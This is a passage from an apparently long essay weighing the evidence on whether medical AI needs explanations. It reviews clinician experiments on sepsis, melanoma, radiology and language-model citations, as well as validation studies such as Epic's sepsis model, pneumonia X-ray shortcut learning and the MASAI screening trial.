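Many treatment decisions, unlike diagnoses, have no agreed right answer. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each doctor treated 16 patients on paper. For some patients, the doctors saw only the case. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI system's suggested doses, or the AI's suggestion with a list of the variables that had influenced it most.

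Adding an explanation to the AI's suggestion made no appreciable difference to how much it changed doctors' prescriptions for either drug. The suggestion alone shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed without it, and the suggestion with an explanation shifted them by 85 ml an hour. For the vasopressor, both shifts were 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Nagendran and colleagues propose that the suggestion alone may already have influenced the doctors as much as it could, or that the explanation, a list of variables, was too basic to be persuasive. There was no agreed correct dose, so the study measured how much the advice influenced doctors, not whether it improved treatment.

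Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Senior doctors gave an average of 1.97 and doctors in training 2.22, and several commented that the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. The ratings were unrelated to how closely a doctor had followed the explained advice, so a hospital can't find out whether explanations work by asking its doctors. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected this, since a rating is also a person's report of what influenced her.

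The kind of explanation may matter more than whether there is one. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians correct and incorrect AI advice on chest X-rays with one of two kinds of explanation. A local explanation marks the parts of the patient's X-ray that support the advice. A global explanation describes how the model works in general, here by showing similar X-rays from earlier cases. When the advice was correct, physicians were more accurate with local explanations than with global ones. They conclude that the kind of explanation affected both performance and trust, even when physicians were unaware of it. The study compared the two kinds with each other, so it doesn't show that either is better than no explanation. Paul Yi, a senior author, said in a Radiological Society of North America press release that "AI is not always right" and warned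 against relying too much on the computer.

Doctors may not like the explanations that expose mistakes best. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* compares three kinds of explanation for a system that estimates how far a cancer has spread. One kind let radiologists check individual lesions, which helped them catch errors about those lesions but not errors in how the system combined them into a stage. When they found errors about lesions, they trusted the system less. They most trusted a different kind of explanation, which resembled clinical reasoning. These findings come from interviews, so they are better evidence of radiologists' impressions than of their accuracy.

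### Confidence rises more than accuracy

Saliency maps and lists of variables don't explain why a feature matters. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' terms. It looks for established signs, such as grey patterns or thick branched lines, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two signs of melanoma. It then names the signs and outlines them on the image. The design is similar to a concept bottleneck. The system's accuracy was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network.

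The researchers asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles, first without AI, then with an AI system's diagnoses alone, and finally with both its diagnoses and its reasons. Accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that the clinicians diagnosed correctly.

| Measure | No AI | Diagnosis alone | Diagnosis with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
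| Agreement with the system | not applicable | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | not applicable | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from seeing the system's diagnosis. Adding reasons raised accuracy by another 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. But the reasons raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system's decisions by about 18%, and both increases were statistically significant. Clinicians also agreed with the system slightly more often. Their agreement with its mistakes rose by nearly five points, but the confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9, so this result suggests a risk without establishing it.

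More confidence without more accuracy can be harmful. A dermatologist who is unsure about a mole may remove it or ask a colleague. If reasons make her surer of a wrong diagnosis, she may do neither. The trust ratings also had little to do with how reliable the system was. In the last phase, clinicians could see whether the system's diagnosis was certain or uncertain, but their average trust was almost identical in the two cases (6.95 and 6.96). When they agreed with the system, they trusted it slightly more if its reasons overlapped with their own. That correlation was very weak, at 0.087, but it is consistent with the idea that plausibility increases trust.

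A second study by the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a gain in accuracy. 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, first with only the system's diagnosis and then with its reasons as well, and their accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. This system was more accurate than the earlier one and showed only the reason it was most confident about. The earlier one listed every sign it detected, including doubtful ones, and the researchers think the extra signs may have confused people.

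The improvement amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. It may also be partly due to seeing each image a second time, because the explained version always came last. The researchers reply that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, although the evidence they cite comes from radiology. But dermatologists could benefit from further practice with the system even if they didn't remember the images. Randomising the order would have separated the effect of the explanations from the effects of repetition and practice. The first study used the same fixed order, which could have favoured the explanations, so its failure to find a significant gain from them is a little more convincing.

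Other experiments have similarly mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps, but the second increase was not significant. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, covers 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Clinicians did better with explanations in five, about the same in six and worse in two. This count gives weak and strong studies equal weight, but it still makes it unlikely that explanations in general greatly improve or worsen clinicians' decisions.

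### Written reasons from language models

Language models can offer an argument instead of a coloured patch, and the format of the argument seems to matter. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, Spitzer and colleagues (2026) compared formats for language-model explanations. Radiologists were most accurate when the model set out its reasoning step by step, and this format also helped them rely on the advice more appropriately. They were more likely to follow incorrect suggestions when the model listed possible diagnoses, even though doctors use such lists every day.

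If that result holds up, hospitals face a harder choice. In the study by Wu and colleagues, asking a model for visible steps often lowered its accuracy on clinical texts, but those steps may help the person who reads them. Either effect could be larger, so a hospital would have to measure how accurate the doctor and the model are together.

Models can also support their advice with citations. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered clinical questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Other physicians judged whether the model's citations supported its answers. The table shows how physicians responded when their first answer differed from the model's.

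| Physician's response | Citation did not support the answer | Citation supported the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was wrong and adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Was right and resisted the model's incorrect answer | 92% | 35% |

A supporting citation made physicians much more willing to follow the model, whether it was right or wrong. The net effect depends on how often the model is wrong. If the percentages in the table held for the hypothetical 90% accurate model, the doctor would make about 78 correct diagnoses without supporting citations and 86 with them. Citations would do net harm only if the model contradicted correct physicians more than about three-quarters as often as it could have corrected mistaken ones.

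However, the physicians did not see the same answer with and without a supporting citation. Questions for which the model found good support may have differed in other ways. For example, they may have been more obscure, so physicians were less confident in their own answers. The percentages therefore can't show how much of the change the citations caused.

Expertise appears to offer some protection against incorrect AI advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin diagnosis with several kinds of explanation, including text from language models. Lay participants tended to follow the AI even when it was wrong, while experienced primary care physicians were better at resisting its mistakes. This matters for patients who consult a language model at home, because they are the least able to notice when a fluent argument is wrong.

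### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

An explanation can mislead a doctor into accepting wrong advice because it comes with reasons, or into rejecting correct advice because the reasons look odd.

Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021) describes an example of over-reliance from outside medicine. Microsoft researchers asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model, and showed only some of them the model's calculations. When an apartment was unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, people who saw the calculations were more likely than the others to accept the model's poor prediction. The calculations were completely faithful to the model, so people can over-rely on a model even when its explanation is true.

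One reason may be that people respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its content. Nagendran and colleagues cite a non-clinical experiment in which explanations made people follow advice more, but good explanations had no more effect than poor ones. They also cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* similarly concludes from clinical research that almost all kinds of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to advice, but don't necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) therefore recommends evaluating a model's persuasiveness separately from its correctness.

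Physicians do not always over-rely on AI advice, though, even when it is poor. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 American critical care physicians on difficult cases for which their AI system often gave bad recommendations. Always following the recommendations would have produced the optimal treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. Physicians chose the optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time with plain recommendations. The researchers think the recommendations prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessments. Physicians who received a less prescriptive form of advice, meant to leave more room for their judgment, chose the optimal treatment only 42.9% of the time.

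Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, uses a model that predicts deaths in hospital to illustrate how an explanation can make a useful model less useful, by leading doctors to wrongly reject its predictions. The model relied on signs including a visit from a priest and a request for a relative to give consent on the patient's behalf. Neither causes death, so a doctor who wants to know why her patient is dying may dismiss the prediction. Shah thinks this would be a mistake if the prediction is accurate, because the right response is to call the family. To decide to do that, she needs to know only that the model was right in nine of the last ten cases.

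The reasons in this example are true, and they look as strange as the pneumonia project's asthma rule. That rule deserved distrust because acting on it would have changed the treatment that made it true. Calling a family doesn't change whether the patient dies, so the link between priests and deaths still holds. Whether a strange reason should worry a doctor depends on how she plans to use the prediction, so she can't decide from an explanation of the model alone.

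However, if a priest has already visited, as in Shah's example, somebody probably knows that the patient is dying and may have called the family, so the prediction could be accurate but add nothing new. The model might also fail at a hospital that doesn't record such visits. A doctor could raise both objections after seeing the explanation, but not from a figure of nine out of ten alone. Although she shouldn't reject the prediction outright, she would have good reason to ask how often the model identifies dying patients before the staff do.

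The example is also an illustration, not an experiment. There is much less evidence on wrongful rejection than on over-reliance. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reported 23.9% over-reliance on wrong output and 4.6% distrust of correct output for a language model that used tools whose results physicians could verify. Those figures do not isolate the effect of giving reasons, but they suggest that over-reliance is the bigger danger with current language models.

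People can also reject good advice that comes without reasons, as Hatherley and colleagues fear. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes an experiment where people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was 86% accurate. They kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with the system and were right only 53.9% of the time, slightly less than people without it. Buijsman takes this as support for explanations, though he accepts that current ones usually fall short. He proposes giving the AI a role in which the human can explain the final decision without explaining the AI. For example, a network might draw a radiologist's attention to a shadow, which she then interprets herself.

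### What written cases leave out

A vignette lets researchers present the same patient to hundreds of clinicians, but it leaves out much of what happens on a ward. Nagendran and colleagues note that a doctor treating sepsis normally sees how the patient responds to a dose and then adjusts it. In a vignette she prescribes once. In practice, she might correct bad advice within an hour, or the advice might harm the patient before she could.

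The mix of cases is artificial too. Half the AI predictions in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues came from deliberately biased models, and half the images in the second melanoma study showed melanomas, whereas most moles that dermatologists see are clearly benign. A clinician who meets a wrong prediction once a month may check less carefully than one who meets several in twenty minutes. Over months, she may also learn which patients the model gets wrong, or stop reading its explanations. A single-sitting experiment can't detect these changes.

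Physical simulations are more realistic. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians assessed six simulated sepsis patients in a mock intensive care room, with a mannequin to examine and an experimenter playing the nurse. They prescribed treatment before and after seeing a safe or unsafe AI recommendation. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a similar simulation study, found that physicians changed their prescriptions in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. They acted as though the advice mattered, even though they knew no patient could die.

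The most important limitation for Hatherley and colleagues' argument is that participants in these experiments see the AI's advice whether they want it or not. The experiments therefore cannot test whether clinicians will avoid opaque systems altogether, which is part of that argument. The experiments also cannot show whether a more accurate diagnosis leads to better health. If the 68-year-old woman's doctor would have given her antibiotics anyway, a correct diagnosis of pneumonia raises the doctor's score in the experiment but does not improve her health.

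## Checking performance directly instead of asking for reasons

A hospital can test whether patients fare better when their doctors use a model by recording what the model predicts, what the doctors do and what happens to the patients. Such a test requires no explanations from the model, and it measures effects on patients, which experiments with written cases cannot do. Some critics of explanation requirements think such tests should determine whether doctors may use a model.

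Their position, the validation view, is that a clinician is justified in using a model's output if the model has passed the tests of safety and reliability that medicine applies to drugs and devices. On the explanation view, she also needs an explanation that lets her understand why the model produced that output. Both sides want models tested and disagree only about whether testing is enough.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

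Alex London, the philosopher who called a blanket preference for simpler models a lethal prejudice, accepts that a structural engineer should be able to explain why her bridge stands, because engineers know almost all the causes involved. Doctors know far less about the body. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London quotes Aristotle's advice that in some matters it is enough to establish that something is so, without asking why.

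He also argues that plausible reasons have harmed patients. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Researchers stopped another trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer, and died more often, than the comparison group. In both cases, doctors could have given their patients a sensible explanation of the treatment.

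London therefore wants regulators to limit each model to named tasks, as they limit a drug to named conditions. Developers would test the model on several sets of patients, look for situations where its accuracy drops, and compare it with existing care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about. Hospitals would keep checking it afterwards.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) describes medical AI as a credence good, which people use because they trust someone else's judgment of it. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but they know the FDA approved it and other experts have examined it. Babic and colleagues say a post-hoc explanation gives a doctor "ersatz understanding", because she feels she understands the model better when she does not.

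They also point out that requiring post-hoc explanations could make predictions worse. If regulators accepted only models that a simple explanation can approximate well, developers would have to avoid the models that are hardest to approximate, which may be the most accurate ones for images and genetic sequences.

Babic and colleagues make an exception to the validation view. They imagine a hospital that uses predictions of kidney damage to decide which patients get scarce dialysis machines. They would use an interpretable model here even if it were less accurate, because fairness requires the hospital to settle the rule and its reasons in advance.

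Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that, for decisions about individual patients, rigorous validation is a more direct way to achieve the goals that people hope explanations will serve. In an earlier talk, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi said that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because of the population it was trained on. Doctors can often learn this from testing. A table of error rates by age and type of scanner would help the doctor treating the 68-year-old woman with a cough anticipate more mistakes than a coloured patch on her X-ray would.

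Defenders of the explanation view reply that a doctor does more than decide whether to believe a prediction. In Bjerring and Busch's breast cancer case, the physician may have good reason to think the system ranks treatments correctly but still be unable to discuss the ranking with his patient. A validated model could meet part of this need by showing how patients like her fared under each treatment. Validation seems less able to help him combine the ranking with what he knows himself. If she has a weak heart and he can't tell whether the ranking already accounts for it, he may count it twice or not at all.

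*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians justify their decisions and can improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI. The experiments with clinicians only weakly support the claim about accuracy, because explanations helped in some and made little difference in others.

### Where a model differs from a drug

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the comparison between AI models and drugs misguided. They prefer to compare a model with a radiography machine, which only specialists may operate because they have to understand it well enough to control the ways it can fail. They add that accepting unexplained drugs isn't an ideal to copy, since researchers should try to find out why treatments work.

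The radiography machine is a better comparison, but it doesn't show that individual predictions need explanations. A radiographer learns in training how the machine works and when it produces misleading images, but she does not receive a separate explanation of each X-ray. Hospitals could train doctors in the same way about a model's known failures, which the hospitals would discover mainly through testing.

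The drug analogy has other weaknesses. A tablet contains the same molecule years after its trial, whereas developers update software. Even if the software stays the same, the hospital may buy new scanners, change its laboratory tests or start admitting different patients. In 2020, Ghassemi worried about what would happen when a new disease appeared and nobody updated the models quickly enough. Unlike a drug's effect, which depends mostly on patients' bodies, a model's accuracy also depends on the habits of the people who record the data.

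A model's mistakes can also be more uniform than those of a group of doctors. Suppose each radiologist in a hospital misses 5% of pneumonias, and that their mistakes are independent. If two radiologists read every X-ray, both will miss only 0.25% of the pneumonias (5% of 5%). If a model also misses 5%, all in patients with a particular kind of implant, running it again will miss the same ones. Drugs can fail in this way too, for instance in people with a certain gene, so models differ from drugs only in degree. But a hospital that applies one model to everyone may expose an entire group of patients to the same error before anybody notices a pattern.

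These differences make a single approval based on one trial less reassuring for a model than for a drug. They are most directly a reason to test the model repeatedly in each hospital. Explanations would be worth requiring only if they revealed faults that the tests miss.

### Moving a model to another hospital

The easiest test uses held-out data. Before training, developers set aside some patients from the same source, and they later check the model on them. External validation tests the finished model on patients from places or times not used to build it. A prospective study runs the model on new patients as they arrive, and a randomised trial compares the care patients receive from doctors who use the model and doctors who don't. Once the model is in routine use, its performance is monitored for any decline.

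Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed how much a held-out test can miss. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same type of neural network on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested each version on X-rays that were not used to train it. The table gives the AUCs.

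| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two sources combined, but only 0.733 within NIH and 0.805 within Mount Sinai. The combined AUC was higher because the network recognised where an X-ray came from. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from NIH, so the source alone helped predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, would give an AUC of 0.861.

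Another network, trained to identify where X-rays came from, was right about 22,050 of 22,062 from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. But removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because the network could identify the source with at least 95% certainty from most individual regions of a typical NIH X-ray. The researchers suspect it was detecting subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images.

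They then tested whether this shortcut caused the loss of accuracy elsewhere. They assembled groups of 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varying only how the cases were divided between the two sources. When the rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the same sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on the same sources but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who relied on held-out data from the original sources would therefore have chosen the network that did worse in Indiana.

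Training a model at the hospital where it will be used doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a neural network could tell X-rays taken on the wards with portable scanners from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted.

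The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the best network runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Mount Sinai's labels also counted a case as pneumonia when a radiologist only raised the possibility, so the networks' task differed slightly between sites. Performance was significantly lower in external validation than in internal validation in three of five comparisons, so a decline was common in this study but not inevitable.

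### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that warns hospital staff of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

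The model's AUC was 0.63, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It set off alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. In 1,000 typical stays, 70 patients would have sepsis, and the model would flag 180 patients, about 23 of them with sepsis.

Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Much of the gap may come from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. But the poor result was not limited to one hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies covering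 922,754 patients or stays and found an average AUC of 0.65.

This case is an imperfect example for a debate about opaque models, because the first version was a form of logistic regression, which is easy to read if the developer publishes its weights. This model was proprietary, and researchers discovered how badly it performed by testing it. Reading it might have helped explain why it did badly. One of its inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, which doctors often start because they already suspect an infection. An alert based on that input would come too late to be much use.

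In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses boosted trees and is therefore opaque. Each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied this version in 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems. A prospective study has an advantage over a test on old records because the model can use only information that has already reached the computer. Both versions scored the same patients every 15 minutes, but only the new one sent alerts.

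The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the health system, while the old one's was between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics or certain tests for infection. An opaque model clearly beat a readable type of model. But Epic had also changed the inputs and the definition of sepsis and added the local adjustment, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement required boosted trees.

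The alarm was also unreliable despite its good AUC. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. To catch that share, one health system had to alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. The researchers also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, because the patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet.

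The result also depends on what counts as one prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) evaluates the new version at another site. It reports an AUC of 0.86 for whole hospital stays but 0.62 for individual predictions, with roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The first figure measures how well the model separates patients who will develop sepsis at some point from those who will not, but the second is more relevant to a nurse who has just received an alert.

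None of these studies shows whether the alarm saves lives. A prospective study can make a useful alarm look inaccurate. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection before any organ fails, the patient may never meet the criteria for sepsis, and the researchers will count the alert as false. To measure the benefit, they need to compare these patients with a similar group whose doctors receive no alerts.

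### A trial with more than 100,000 women

The MASAI trial in Sweden made such a comparison for breast cancer screening. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to the AI group and 52,872 to the standard group between April 2021 and December 2022.

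The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to call AI-supported screening "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result met this criterion.

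The researchers did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). ICT&health's headline, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), overstates the evidence. The AI group had fewer interval cancers of several worrying types, such as 75 invasive cancers compared with 89 in the other group, but the researchers present these counts only as a description.

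The gains on other measures were clearer. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women correctly received a negative result. Earlier reports from the trial, summarised by ICT&health, found that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The percentages imply that screening with AI found about 340 cancers and missed about 82 that appeared before the next screening, while screening without AI found about 260 and missed about 93. AI-supported screening therefore found around 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would be needed to distinguish these cases and to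 learn whether fewer women die.

MASAI is good evidence for the validation view, because it gives a health service strong grounds for using a particular system in a particular way without knowing how the system recognises a tumour. It doesn't show that explanations are useless, since no group in the trial received the same system with a different explanation. It also tested the software in combination with radiologists and rules, so a clinic that used the same software to replace both radiologists could not rely on the result.

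Language models are harder to check this way. A mammography system does one job, but a doctor can ask a language model about a dose, a rash or a letter from another hospital, and success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. Small changes in how a model is used can also affect its performance, as Wu and colleagues found when they asked models to show their steps. Under London's principle, a hospital would have to choose the tasks, keep the model's version and instructions constant, and test that combination with its own doctors. It would have to repeat the tests when the developer replaced the model.

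### Faults that pass the tests

Suppose a model for deciding which pneumonia patients to send home is tested on 10,000 patients. A certain group makes up 1% of them, and the model makes no dangerous mistakes on those 100 patients. If the true rate of dangerous mistakes in the group were 3%, the chance of seeing none among 100 patients would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test cannot rule out a rate of nearly 3%. If hospitals then used the model for a million patients, 10,000 would belong to the group, and up to 300 of them could come to harm. To rule out rates above 0.3%, the developer would need to see no dangerous mistakes among 1,000 patients from the group, which means testing 100,000 patients altogether unless she recruits specifically from the group.

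Randomised trials have the same problem, despite their size. A group that made up 1% of the women in MASAI would have had about 530 members and about one interval cancer in each half of the trial. That is too few cancers to show whether AI-supported screening is safe for such a group.

Larger errors are also easy to overlook if nobody examines the group separately. If the model is wrong about 10% of patients in general but 50% of the group's 100 patients, its overall error rate across 10,000 patients rises only from 10% to 10.4%. Chance alone often causes a difference that large in a sample of that size. Anyone who looked at the group separately would notice the problem at once. Tests by age, sex and ethnicity are now common, but few people would think of checking the model on patients with a particular implant, or those who arrived on a weekend.

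The asthma rule from the pneumonia project would have passed even a separate test on the historical records of asthmatic patients, because these patients did die less often under existing care. External validation at any hospital that treated asthma the same way would also have confirmed the rule, as would a prospective study in which the model ran silently, without affecting treatment. The prediction becomes dangerous only when doctors act on it and send the patients home.

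Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem with models that read images. X-rays of collapsed lungs often show the chest tube that doctors have inserted to treat the condition. A network that has learned to detect the tube may perform well at many hospitals but then miss collapsed lungs in emergency department patients who haven't been treated yet.

A randomised trial could reveal the asthma problem, but only after patients had died, and it might miss the problem even then. The earlier example assumed that 20% of asthmatic patients would die at home and 5% in intensive care, while 11% of other patients would die either way. In a trial of 10,000 people, 5% of whom have asthma, each half would include 250 asthmatic patients. About 12 of them would die under usual care, and 50 would die if doctors followed the model and sent them home. The overall death rate would be 10.7% under usual care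 and about 11.5% with the model, a difference that could be due to chance. Again, the researchers would have to analyse asthmatic patients separately to find the problem.

London instead takes the asthma rule as a reason to validate each model for the exact decision it will support and to forbid other uses. He says the model that learned the rule was right about who is likely to die under standard practice, which its data could show. Such a model could even help find patients who need more care than they usually get, but it would be a mistake to use it to decide who can safely go without hospital care. If the data had recorded each patient's treatment in enough detail, he adds, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He also warns that a readable model may tempt people to treat its associations as causes.

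This principle is sound and would have kept the pneumonia models out of use. But hospitals can apply it only if they recognise when a decision differs from the one the data support. In the pneumonia project, the researchers noticed the difference by reading the asthma rule. People validating a model can therefore use explanations to help decide which groups to test and which assumptions to doubt, even if explanations are poor evidence that a prediction is right.

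### Can validation keep people in control?

Cinà and colleagues defend explanations on the basis of this kind of contribution. They agree that explanations cannot replace evidence that a model works, and they call the choice between the two a "false dichotomy". Their main claim is that explanations help prevent a loss of control that rigorous validation alone cannot prevent.

Cinà and colleagues argue partly from the weaknesses of trials, which often include unrepresentative patients, take years, cost a lot and go out of date. MASAI's main result, for example, appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined. Most trials of new drugs also fail, so Cinà and colleagues advise against starting many trials of models that nobody understands. Researchers could use an explanation to spot a clinically implausible model before any patient takes part, or to decide which characteristics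 to balance between the two groups in a trial.

They also think doctors can help to monitor models in use. They concede that when an explanation highlights an area of an image, a doctor still has to guess what the model detected there. But they see patient records as different because each input has a clear meaning. If the explanation highlights a patient's weight and blood sugar, the doctor can judge whether this makes sense and report it if it doesn't. Many such reports could expose a fault that affects a whole group of patients. They fear that without some understanding of why a model produces its outputs, clinicians will merely carry out proven interventions and care will become less human.

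The authors have moderated this case over time. In their preprint, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, called explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control", which became "a useful tool" in the published version. The preprint also claimed that developers discard the vast majority of models before testing because explanations show them to be implausible. The published version claims only that this may happen. Nor do the authors ask for a hard legal requirement to explain. They suggest that guidelines allow explanation techniques and require developers to justify their choice of technique. (Cinà worked part-time for Pacmed, a company in Amsterdam, during the research.)

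Babic and colleagues had already made the most likely counterargument. If an explanation is an approximation that may not reflect the actual reasons, a doctor who relies on it has only a feeling of control. The explanation can also hinder an investigation after a mistake by directing attention to the wrong cause. They would rather let doctors change the inputs and see how the output changes. This gives doctors accurate information about the model's behaviour, but many people would call it an explanation too, and it resembles the kind that the Court of Justice suggested for credit scores.

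London argues that people control a model by deciding what it may be used for, and hold its developer to account by checking its results. He compares this with a doctor's intuition, which is much harder to inspect or improve. The worry that clinicians will become mere executors also seems to be as much about how hospitals organise work as about whether models give explanations. Doctors keep some control if they may overrule a model that gives no reasons, but they lose control if they must follow its advice, however well explained.

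The two sides disagree less about audits. Babic and colleagues accept that researchers can use approximate explanations to form hypotheses and improve a system, and Ghassemi recommended explanations for auditing and monitoring models. They oppose making explanations a condition of approval or relying on them for decisions about individual patients. Cinà and colleagues place more trust in the bedside doctor to check the model. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues is evidence against that trust when the model reads images, since clinicians often followed biased models whose maps pointed to the wrong part of the body. It does not settle the question for patient records, where Cinà and colleagues have a stronger argument.

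Validation can protect patients only if someone does it and acts on the result. In 2021, Babic and colleagues reported that most medical AI devices had reached the American market by a route that requires developers to show substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A doctor who trusted such a device as much as an approved drug would have been assuming evidence that often did not exist. Even published evidence doesn't always change practice. In August 2025, four years after the study that found an AUC of 0.63, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of its sepsis model.
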